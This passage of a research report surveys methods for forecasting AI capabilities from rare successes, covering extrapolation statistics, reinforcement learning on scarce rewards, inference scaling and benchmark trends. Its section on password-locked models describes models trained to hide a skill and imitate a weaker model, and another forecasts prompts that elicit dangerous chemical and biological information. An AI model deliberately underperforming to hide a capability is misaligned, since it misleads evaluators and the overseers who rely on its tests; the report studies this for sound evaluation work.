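These experiments also leave out much of what distinguishes one current release from the next. Nearly all of them tested models that had only been pre-trained, and asked for short answers without tools. Developers now add long periods of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, and then run the model in a scaffold.

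Reinforcement learning gives one reason to expect a closer link between rare and reliable success than the scaling curves suggest. A model that solves a task once in twenty attempts can learn from those successes, while a model that never solves it can learn only if training also rewards partial progress or easier versions of the task. But a developer may not train on the task in question, and none of these experiments tested the idea. AISI's results also don't show how much of the jump on Zero Energy from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra came from pre-training, reinforcement learning, or the setup error that favoured Astra.

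## Estimating success rates too small to observe

A tester who sees a model fail ten times in a row cannot tell whether it succeeds on 5 percent of attempts or one in a million. The difference affects how soon reliable competence would follow. If each generation multiplies the odds of success by 8.7, reaching 80 percent takes two generations from the larger rate and seven from the smaller one. At the smaller rate, a tester would need about three million attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

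Researchers have tried to estimate very low success rates with fewer attempts by sampling only until a model succeeds, extrapolating from the inputs most likely to work, modelling how success rates vary across a test, and splitting long tasks into steps.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lets the number of attempts vary from item to item. A model attempts an item until it has succeeded r times, and if this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r / K. The paper sets r to 1 or 2 and stops after about 100,000 attempts. Easy items need few attempts, so most of the attempts go to the hard ones.

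They then linked this rate to model size. If the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power law when the model grows, multiplying the token probabilities gives

success rate = e^(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters, c reflects how hard the item is and α how quickly larger models improve on it. Taking logarithms twice turns this curve into a straight line, so a forecaster can fit it to small models and extend it to a larger one.

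For the test, Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, each on a different mixture of text. They fitted the line to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the success rate of the largest. The tasks were programming problems, questions about dates, and a puzzle called Emoji Movie, in which the model names a film from a string of emojis.

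| Task | Measured rate, largest model | Forecast from one curve for the whole test | Forecast from a separate curve for each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Programming, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Dates, second series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline error of 0.05 percent is the smallest among the four forecasts in the last column. The others were off by about 3, 2 and 19 percent of the measured rate, and the largest error was on the task with the lowest rate. Even so, the smaller models' success rates of around 1 in 100,000 rose steadily with model size, though an ordinary test would have recorded those rates as zero.

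These results are good evidence that tiny success rates can be meaningful, but the forecasts covered only a short range. The largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, and its success rates were all 6 percent or lower, so the experiment never followed a task from rare success to reliable competence. The method also doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because correct guesses hide what small models can actually do.

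The estimate r / K is also biased, because sampling stops at a success. When the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the estimate averages about nine times the true rate with r = 1 and about twice the true rate with r = 2. A tester can remove the bias by using (r − 1) / (K − 1) with r of at least 2.

Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which the model has to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five, success rates grew faster with model size than the formula allows. On the other three, the shape of the curve was unclear because some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The researchers suggest that a larger model may contain several internal mechanisms for the same task, with a better one taking over as size increases, but their only test was to show that a curve based on this idea fits the data.

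They also proved that tasks with several steps should behave in the opposite way. If the success rate on every step follows the law, the rate on the whole task improves more slowly than the law predicts, because easy steps drive the early gains and the hardest step limits the later ones. A forecast based on the early gains would be too optimistic. This matters because most of the worrying capabilities involve long agent tasks.

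*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes 2024 work that used simpler, smaller tasks to predict emergent abilities. The researchers found these abilities harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable.

### Extrapolating from the likeliest inputs

A developer may test a model on a thousand inputs before release and then receive billions from users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast the worst results from those later inputs. They call the chance that a particular input produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. This is the success rate on a single item, though the "success" may be something the developer wants to prevent.

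The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each input in a small evaluation. If the behaviour is one exact piece of text, the model's own token probabilities give p without any sampling, however small it is.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of inputs that score at least as high, called the survival probability, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
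4. Extend the line to a much smaller share. The score at 1 in 100,000 is the forecast for the worst of 100,000 inputs.

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. It shows that the highest values from a wide range of distributions follow one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape is the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line straight.

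The resulting curve has the same form as the one Hu and colleagues used, with the number of inputs in place of the number of parameters. Suppose the line puts the success rate at 0.01 percent for the best of 100 inputs and 0.1 percent for the best of 1,000. The forecast is then 0.56 percent for the best of 10,000 and 2 percent for the best of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each request and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all settings, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 86 percent when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000.

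The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fifty-fold, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the line fit, and underestimates are the worse mistake for a safety team.

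In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key information. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly forecast whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

With only ten points, the line is sensitive to which inputs are in the evaluation. The method also assumes that later inputs resemble the tested ones, but a determined attacker will adapt. Jones and colleagues tested the method on deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation, so applying it to billions of queries is an extrapolation they could not test.

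It is also hard to apply to long tasks. Hu and colleagues note that a task can have many correct solutions, so the probability of any one text is a poor guide to the chance of success. Estimating the success rate for each input then requires many full attempts. Predicting it from a model's internal activations before it answers would take less computation, but Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* that the rank correlation between these predictions and measured success on competition mathematics fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as an open model from OpenAI reasoned for longer.

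### Predicting thousands of attempts from dozens

To estimate pass@k for a large k, such as 1,000, a tester can make a few dozen attempts at each item, calculate pass@k for small k, and extrapolate, usually by fitting a straight line on log-log axes. Kazdan and colleagues identified statistical faults in this approach, besides the risk that the fitted slope is temporary.

Ordinary line fitting treats pass@1, pass@2 and so on as separate measurements, but they all come from the same attempts. For a single item with at least one success and one failure, any one of these numbers determines the others. Line fitting also assumes that every point is equally uncertain. For ten attempts at an item with a 5 percent success rate, the variance of the estimate of pass@10 is about fifty times that of pass@1. The fitted lines sometimes forecast success rates above 100 percent.

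Kazdan and colleagues instead fit the distribution of success rates across items directly, assuming it is a Beta distribution. They find the two parameters that make the observed counts of successes most likely, then calculate pass@k from the fitted distribution. They make each new attempt on the item with the fewest successes so far, choosing the one with the fewest attempts if several are tied. This concentrates attempts on the hard items, which determine pass@k at large k.

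The forecasts were checked using 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 items, which covered mathematics, programming and breaking safety rules. The new method came closest to the true values of pass@k across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'. An earlier method, which also used a Beta distribution but first sorted the observed rates into bins, consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

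The forecast still depends on a guess about items that nobody has seen the model solve. On the skewed test from earlier, the model solves about 34.5 percent of items within 100 attempts, and the fitted Beta distribution predicts about 59 percent within 10,000. But the same results could come from a test on which every unsolved item is impossible for the model, and then pass@10,000 would still be about 34.5 percent.

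Kazdan and colleagues examined a similar case, with half the items easy and half impossible. Spreading attempts evenly led to forecasts that were too high, and concentrating them on the unsolved items corrected this faster. Their method also assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not cover an agent that learns from earlier failures. They could not check rates below about 1 in 10,000, and they acknowledge that developers may need to forecast several orders of magnitude further.

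### Multiplying the steps of a long task

Google DeepMind's 2024 tests of dangerous capabilities used two other methods for agent tasks that a model never completed. One estimates the success rate from milestones, the intermediate results on the way to a solution. The other estimates it from how much help the model needs from an expert. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared both kinds of estimate with success rates measured over complete runs.

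In the milestone method, testers run the model on each milestone separately, starting it as if it had already passed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates. If a task has two milestones and the model passes each 5 percent of the time, it completes the task once in 400 attempts on average. A hundred complete runs would have a 78 percent chance of producing no successes. A hundred runs on each milestone instead would cut the variance of the estimate to about a tenth.

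Højmark and colleagues chose ten tasks, mostly from GAIA, in which each step depended on the one before. They gave the tasks to GPT-4o or, for some easier ones, GPT-3.5-turbo, and ran each complete task and each milestone 100 times. When they counted a complete run as successful only if it passed every milestone in order, the measured success rate fell within the 97.5 percent confidence interval of the estimate from the milestone runs on nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any run with the right final answer, the measured rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the estimates were systematically too low.

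Multiplying the milestones' success rates underestimated how often the models succeeded, because the milestones describe only one route to the answer and the models found others. These tasks suited the method because they were so sequential. The underestimate would probably be worse in a large programming project, where a developer can fix several problems in any order.

The expert method fared worse. At each step the model produces several possible continuations, and testers rank them by the probability the model gave them. An expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. If it is at position i, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by

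1 / (i × (i + 1))

The factor is at most one half, even if the model's first suggestion is always right. A model that needs no help on a 20-step task would therefore get an estimated success rate of about one in a million. Højmark and colleagues found little correlation between these estimates and the measured rates, and every estimate was too low. The right correction depends on how likely the model was to choose a useful continuation by itself, which the continuation's position in the list does not show. They concluded that the method is unreliable for safety decisions and suggested borrowing techniques for simulating rare events from other fields.

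*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a model fails every run at every milestone, the conclusions testers can draw depend on the consequences of a failure. If a model fails ten times at each of a task's four milestones, the results are still compatible, at 97.5 percent confidence, with a success rate of 8.8 percent at every milestone. At that rate, about one run in 16,600 would pass all four without a failure.

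A try is one attempt at one milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, we can conclude from the record that its chance of finishing stays below 1 percent for up to 169 tries. If the agent keeps its progress after each milestone, we can conclude this for only up to 10 tries. A tester who doesn't know whether failures will erase an attacker's progress should use the limit of 10.

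These guarantees assume that no other route to the goal exists, an assumption that failed in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues. They also assume that the success rate at each milestone never rises above the tested rate, whatever happened earlier in the run. It is not enough for this to hold on average across runs. Suppose a task has two milestones, and 5 percent of runs go well from the start and pass both, while the rest pass neither. Testing each milestone separately gives a rate of 5 percent for each, and multiplying them gives an estimate of 0.25 percent for the whole task, but the true rate is 5 percent.

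### From more attempts to the next model

Tail extrapolation and pass@k prediction forecast what the same model will do with more inputs or more attempts. Methods that use milestones or expert help estimate what it would do in one complete run. All four can help a developer estimate what millions of users could get out of a model already on sale. Forecasting the next model's performance requires an extra assumption, such as that one of its attempts is as likely to succeed as a fixed number of attempts by the current model.

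The method of Hu and colleagues forecasts a larger model's success rate, but the forecast depends heavily on the assumed curve. Suppose one model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts and its successor once in 1,000. If each generation adds the same amount to the log-odds, the next four models will succeed on 1, 9, 50 and 91 percent of attempts. If the success rate instead follows the formula of Hu and colleagues, and each generation multiplies the model's size by the same factor, the next three models will succeed on 0.56, 2 and 5.4 percent, and reaching 80 percent will take twelve generations after the successor.

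The two curves still give different forecasts once rare successes appear, but the gap is smaller. If success rates in two successive generations are 2 and 5.4 percent, the first curve reaches 80 percent a little over four generations later, and the second reaches it nine generations later. None of these studies tested its forecasts on a developer's successive flagship releases.

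## Raising a rare success without a new model

Developers and some users keep working on a model after its release, so a model that rarely completes a task may become reliable at it before its successor arrives. Forecasts for the next release don't account for this because they treat the current model's success rate as fixed.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed early work of this kind in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They covered tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better training data. To compare these techniques, they estimated how much extra training compute would have raised a model's score as much. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original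 training. The estimates came from published results on models that are now old. They also describe average scores, which can rise without any single task becoming reliable.

### How training uses a rare success

Reinforcement learning can turn an occasional success into a habit, because it strengthens whatever the model did in its successful attempts. In a common version called GRPO, each attempt is judged against the others in its group:

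advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of 64 attempts at a task succeeds and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The success has an advantage of about 7.9 and each failure about −0.13, so training pushes the model strongly towards the successful attempt. If all 64 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that task.

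| Success rate on the task | Chance of at least one success in 64 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95 percent chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 59 |
| 1% | 47% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | about 30,000 |

When a model succeeds 1 percent of the time, almost half of its training groups contain a success to reinforce, whereas at 0.01 percent fewer than one group in 150 does. Kazdan and colleagues mention choosing the group size as a practical use for their forecasts of pass@k, since developers who train on hard problems need groups large enough to include a success.

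*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of such training, describes a run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not do the task at all. The failure is easier to miss in a mixture of tasks because, according to *POPE* (2026), the model keeps improving on the easy problems while it stops learning on the hard ones. *POPE* also notes that an attempt can score zero only because a length limit cut it off before the model reached its answer.

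Training on rare successes also needs an accurate grader. When the success rate is low, wrong answers that the grader passes can outnumber correct ones, and training then mostly rewards wrong answers.

### Training from no successes at all

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) compared four reinforcement learning methods on a puzzle. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters was given a list of connections that formed a star and had to find the path from the centre to the end of one arm. When the star had three arms of three points each, the model began with a success rate of about 20 percent and learned the puzzle with all four methods. All four failed when the star had ten arms of ten points each, a puzzle the model never solved. Three of the methods were meant to cope with scarce successes, for example by rewarding useful intermediate steps,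 but they also needed some attempts to reach the right answer to identify which steps were useful.

Training on easier puzzles, with five arms of five points each, raised the success rate. A model that trained only on these solved about 65 percent of the ten-arm puzzles, and one that trained on an equal mixture of both solved about 85 percent. Some easier puzzles didn't help. When the stars had only two arms, the model learned to explore two arms and then stop, and when the arms had only two points, it learned to look up the answer without searching.

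These results come from one small model on one artificial puzzle, but they make a lack of successes less reassuring. The model went from no successes on a task to a 65 percent success rate after training on an easier version, without practising the task itself.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a different way to improve a model that starts with no successes. They wrote programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old computer game, in a new syntax that no model could have seen. A model with 4 billion parameters failed every puzzle in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Training with a pass-or-fail reward did not help. Partial credit for each test that a program passed helped for about 100 steps, but progress then stalled with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.

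The researchers then used partial credit only as a warm-up and switched to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps the model still produced a complete solution less than 1 percent of the time. But with 768 attempts per step, even a 0.5 percent success rate gives training about four successes per step to learn from. The success rate then rose sharply, and the trained model solved the whole family. Because the stage of rare success occurred only during the training run, someone who tested the model only before and after would have seen it go from 0 to 100 percent.

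Other work first makes the hard problems easier. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) collected problems that a model had failed 64 times in a row. Training on them directly led to little or no improvement, but rewriting them in easier formats raised accuracy. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) combines the model's own reasoning with expert solutions before reinforcement learning begins, to give the model some ability to build on.

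Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new skills or only makes it use existing ones more consistently. According to Sun and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found that trained models beat their untrained versions with one attempt per problem, but that the untrained versions did as well or better with many attempts. On the second view, training helps a model solve on its first attempt (pass@1) some tasks it could already solve within many attempts (pass@k), but does not help with tasks it would fail in any number of attempts.

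That would support the near-term claim for individual items with rare successes, but not always for a whole test. On the skewed test from earlier, with a score of 5 percent, pass@100 was 34.5 percent. Even if training turned all of that into first-attempt success, the score would be far below 80 percent. The Manufactoria result shows that training can exceed this limit, at least when the task offers partial credit. The trained models in that study also did better on harder versions of familiar problems and on new combinations of practised skills, but remained weak on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

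### Recovering a hidden skill

Sometimes a model has a skill that ordinary prompts fail to bring out. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created this situation deliberately. They trained models to perform well only if the prompt contained a secret password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to restore the hidden performance without the password.

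When the task required a long answer, such as a program or a mathematical solution, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice exam MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Fine-tuning on examples from one part of a subject also usually restored performance in the others, in some cases even when the researchers had locked each part with a different password.

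Demonstrations written by a weaker model were much less effective. The locked model ended up better than the weaker one but often well short of its real ability, however many examples it saw. This is a problem for a developer testing its best model, because there may be no one who can supply better examples. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model to test Claude 3 for dangerous skills.

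They also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations, checking only whether each answer was right. In one method, the model wrote 640 solutions, trained on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability, because the weak model it was imitating sometimes wrote a working program. On mathematics, the imitated model was so weak that it hardly ever produced a correct solution, and training recovered less. A model locked into producing random text did not recover at all. As in the star puzzles, it mattered whether the model sometimes succeeded before training began.

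Real hidden skills may be harder to recover than these, because the researchers trained each model to be good at the task before hiding the skill. In a small experiment, models that had never learned to perform well without the password needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models that learned the skill before it was hidden. A failed attempt at fine-tuning is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks a skill.

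### Forecasting a larger model by fine-tuning a smaller one

Fine-tuning can also provide information about models that do not exist yet. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, observed that a fine-tuned model starts to do better than guessing at a smaller scale than a model that only receives a few examples in its prompt. More fine-tuning data moves the starting point to still weaker models. They described a model's score as

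score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the pre-training loss, B is the score from guessing, E is the loss below which the score starts to rise, and A is how steeply it rises. The starting point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

To make a forecast, they took copies of a 3-billion-parameter model from different points in its training, fine-tuned each on different amounts of data, and fitted both formulas together. They then reduced D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

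The researchers checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on four standard tests. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss, the researchers' threshold for success. The forecasts extended to models trained with 4.3 times as much compute on MMLU and 3.9 times as much on a set of mathematical word problems, but only about twice as much on the other two tests. Google's PaLM used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, so even the longest-range of these forecasts would not have covered that gap.

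Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody has been able to check. Meta's Llama 2 models scored between 0.04 and 0.16 percent on APPS, a difficult programming test. Their method predicted that a model of the same kind would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). The largest Llama 2 had 70 billion.

The method predicts when a model will begin to succeed, but not when it will become reliable. Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the starting point, and they suspect that it may help less with agent tasks that combine many skills. They contrast their fourfold range with the thousandfold increase in compute covered by OpenAI's forecasts, which were for tasks on which models had already begun to improve. Progress is much easier to forecast once a model has started to succeed, which is a reason to take verified rare successes seriously.

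### Longer runs

Letting the model work for longer is a cheaper way to raise a success rate. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests that AISI and Irregular had run on their own private cyber tasks with unusually large budgets, 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Both let the models condense earlier parts of a run so that they could continue past the limit on how much text they can hold at once. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

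Every doubling of the token budget raised AISI's success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. If that pattern continued, the model would need about 31 billion tokens per attempt to reach 80 percent, so extra tokens would make a rare success fairly common long before they made it reliable. Runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so at the same price per token, an attempt with 31 billion would cost roughly $6,000.

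Irregular's preferred measure, cost per success, divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If a model completes a task on 5 percent of its attempts and each attempt costs $10, a success costs about $200, which could be cheap for someone who can recognise a success and try again. Cost per success falls at first as the token budget grows, then rises because the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong.

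AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July, shows a larger effect on reliability. One recent model's 80 percent time horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models at the time, it rose from about 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated that these horizons double every 4.7 months at the lower limit, so raising the limit twentyfold lengthened them by about as much as a year of progress. This is strong evidence that, at least in this field, a fixed model can become reliable on tasks it used to fail if it is given more tokens.

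A small token budget hurts performance most on long tasks. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from millions for an hour of work to billions for a week. No model completed The Last Ones, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours, on a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who set a lower limit could have run hundreds of attempts without seeing a rare success.

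### Better attempts or more of them

A larger budget can improve an attempt or just let the model make more guesses. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, separated these effects in experiments at AISI. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with the same simple scaffold. The tests were FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects), HealthBench (medical conversations) and TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line). Models could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and they received feedback on whether each answer was right in only one of the two conditions.

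| Test | Budget raised beyond the usual limit | Repeated answers, no feedback | Repeated answers, with feedback | Same budget split into ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +11.7 | +5.3 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +11.9 | +9.3 | +25.2 | +18.9 |
| TerminalBench | +1.3 | +8.4 | +12.4 | +6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +0.3 | +12.7 | +16.0 | +2.8 |
| HealthBench | +0.3 | +12.7 | +15.7 | +28.3 |

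The figures are percentage points averaged over models. The columns overlap, so they cannot be added together. The budget gains for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figures are based on only 12 problems.

More tokens barely helped on the two software tests, but their usual limits were already high, about 7 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. AISI saw gains of about 25 percent on software tasks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Broken tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro may also explain some of its plateau, since more tokens cannot fix them.

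Much of the benefit from repeated answers came from the scoring, which counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, even when the model could not identify which one. When the researchers counted only one answer per run, scores fell on most tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct fix kept it. A user would notice the improved reliability on SWE-Bench Pro, but much of the gain on HealthBench came, as with pass@k, from counting any correct answer among several attempts.

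Feedback can make extra attempts useful if the same feedback is available outside the test. A programmer can run the software's tests, and models in AISI's cyber tests likewise received confirmation when they had completed a task. Medical questions usually come with no such feedback.

### The same model in a different harness

The scaffold, or harness, can matter as much as the budget. The ARC Prize foundation runs ARC-AGI, a series of tests that use unfamiliar puzzles. In February 2026, a search system by the developer Johan Land scored 72.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle comes with solved examples, so a system can try many possible rules and reject those that don't fit. Extra attempts can therefore produce dependable answers, but that reliability depends on the whole system, and the search adds to the cost.

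ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed puzzles with small interactive worlds whose rules the model has to discover. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses and published both results on the same day. The model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which is the same for all developers' models, and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's context during a long run. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare models. The second harness appears to have raised the score by making better use of each run, not by allowing more tries, and the gain is larger than the gap between many successive releases. But the model was already succeeding often with the standard harness, so the result does not show that a better harness could do the same for a model that scores 5 percent.

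### Whether newer models need less help

Newer models gain less from extra attempts. On all five tests used by McFadyen and colleagues, splitting a budget into ten runs helped recent models less than older ones. On FrontierMath, three of the newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Newer models also gained less from repeated answers on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, probably because they more often got the task right the first time. These trends come from only six models.

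Newer models gain more from long runs. AISI and Irregular found that models released before November 2025 often stopped improving early, while later ones kept solving more tasks as their token budgets grew. For models released in the year to July 2026, the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Testing each generation with the same small token limit will therefore underestimate both the newest model and the speed of progress.

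A model may eventually become good enough that the token limit stops mattering for a given set of tasks. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber tests with only 2.5 million tokens, although the longest takes a person 12 hours.

To separate new skills from steadier ones, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on every test where the researchers compared them, and they solved those tasks more consistently on all but HealthBench. Both gains were largest on the hardest tasks in FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cyber tests. But AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the test, so a developer may lose a hard-won success when it moves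 to the next model.

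## Benchmark scores from near zero to saturation

On several public benchmarks, the best models' scores rose from about 6 percent or lower to above 80 percent within 9 to 28 months. These scores are success rates over a whole test, so they don't show whether the items that one model solved occasionally were the ones its successor solved reliably.

### Tests that began near the floor

Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath contain 290 private problems, and Tier 4 contains 48 private research problems that can take experts weeks. In the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students write full proofs. The months in brackets count from the first score in each row.

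| Test | Near the floor | Middle | High | Changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1.96%, October 2023 | Past 50% by February 2026 | 80.9% by February 2026 (28 at most) | Full set replaced by 500 checked items; single answers replaced by agents |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Under 2%, November 2024 | 50%, March 2026 (16) | 87%, June 2026 (19) | Tenfold token budget, November 2025; corrected set, June 2026 |
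| Humanity's Last Exam | 8%, early 2025 | 61.4%, September 2026 (about 20) | Not reached by then | Tools and budgets differ between runs |
| Olympiad proofs | Under 5%, USAMO, spring 2025 | – | Gold-medal level, IMO, July 2025 (about 4) | Different contest, problems and graders |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0%, May 2025 | Past 50% by February 2026 | 84.6%, February 2026 (9); 95.0%, September 2026 (16) | Some entries are search systems built around a model |
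| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.3%, July 2025 | 38%, March 2026 (8) | 88%, June 2026 (11); 97.6%, September 2026 (14) | Tenfold token budget, November 2025; two problems fixed, January 2026; corrected set, June 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 (6) | 99.9%, September 2026 (6), only with OpenAI's context management | Two harnesses on the same day |

Three of these tests began below 2 percent, and ARC-AGI-3 began at 0.5 percent, too low to count even as rare success. That near-zero score in March did not rule out rapid progress. ARC Prize measured 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September, both far above the starting point but short of reliable competence.

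The olympiad row is the weakest evidence in the table. The systems that reached gold-medal level in July were different from the ones experts had graded in spring, and they faced different problems. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) points out that the grading at the IMO was unusually good, because the official judges marked the AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. But the contest has only six problems, so even a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 54 percent.

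### Tier 4 score by score

Tier 4 has the most detailed record. In July 2025, o4-mini led with 6.3 percent, or three problems, while most leading models scored zero, according to AI World. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro then solved six problems, or 13 percent. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro raised the best score from 19 to 31 percent, according to *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026). GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 percent in March. On the corrected set, GPT-5.5 then scored about 75 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

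In log-odds, the best score rose by about 0.28 a month from July to March, a pace that would have taken it to 80 percent around October 2026. Between March and June it rose by about 0.83 a month, three times as fast. Epoch AI also replaced the problem set in those months, so although newer models were certainly better, some of the acceleration probably came from the corrections.

Epoch AI had also changed the test earlier. In November 2025 it raised the token budget tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens, and it reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. In January 2026 it found one fault in its grader and one in a problem statement. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that Epoch AI regraded the old answers to one problem and reran the other, but only for models that had scored above 10 percent. These changes were well justified, but a lead time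 measured from July 2025 to June 2026 spans two somewhat different tests.

For OpenAI's models, the record supports the near-term claim better when counted in months than in releases. Their scores rose from 6 to about 75 percent in eleven months, but this took at least four releases: GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5. A forecast of reliable competence in about a year would have been nearly right, but "one or two generations" after o4-mini would have meant GPT-5 Pro or GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 13 and 31 percent. Anthropic's models improved faster, from below 10 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 as recently as early 2026 to 88 percent for Fable 5 in June.

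### Whether the same items became reliable

The near-term claim is about tasks on which a model has already succeeded. A researcher could test it directly by listing the items that a model solves on, say, 1 to 20 percent of attempts, then running the next release many times on the same items. The closest thing to this test began in October 2025, when Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled the organisation's existing runs on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3.

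Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the 290 problems 32 times. Based on earlier work, it expected pass@k to rise in proportion to the logarithm of k, which would mean that enough attempts could solve every problem. Instead, the gain from each doubling of k shrank as k grew.

| Runs of GPT-5 | Problems solved at least once | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% |
| 2 | 101 | 35% |
| 4 | 114 | 39% |
| 8 | 123 | 43% |
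| 16 | 130 | 45% |
| 32 | 134 | 46% |

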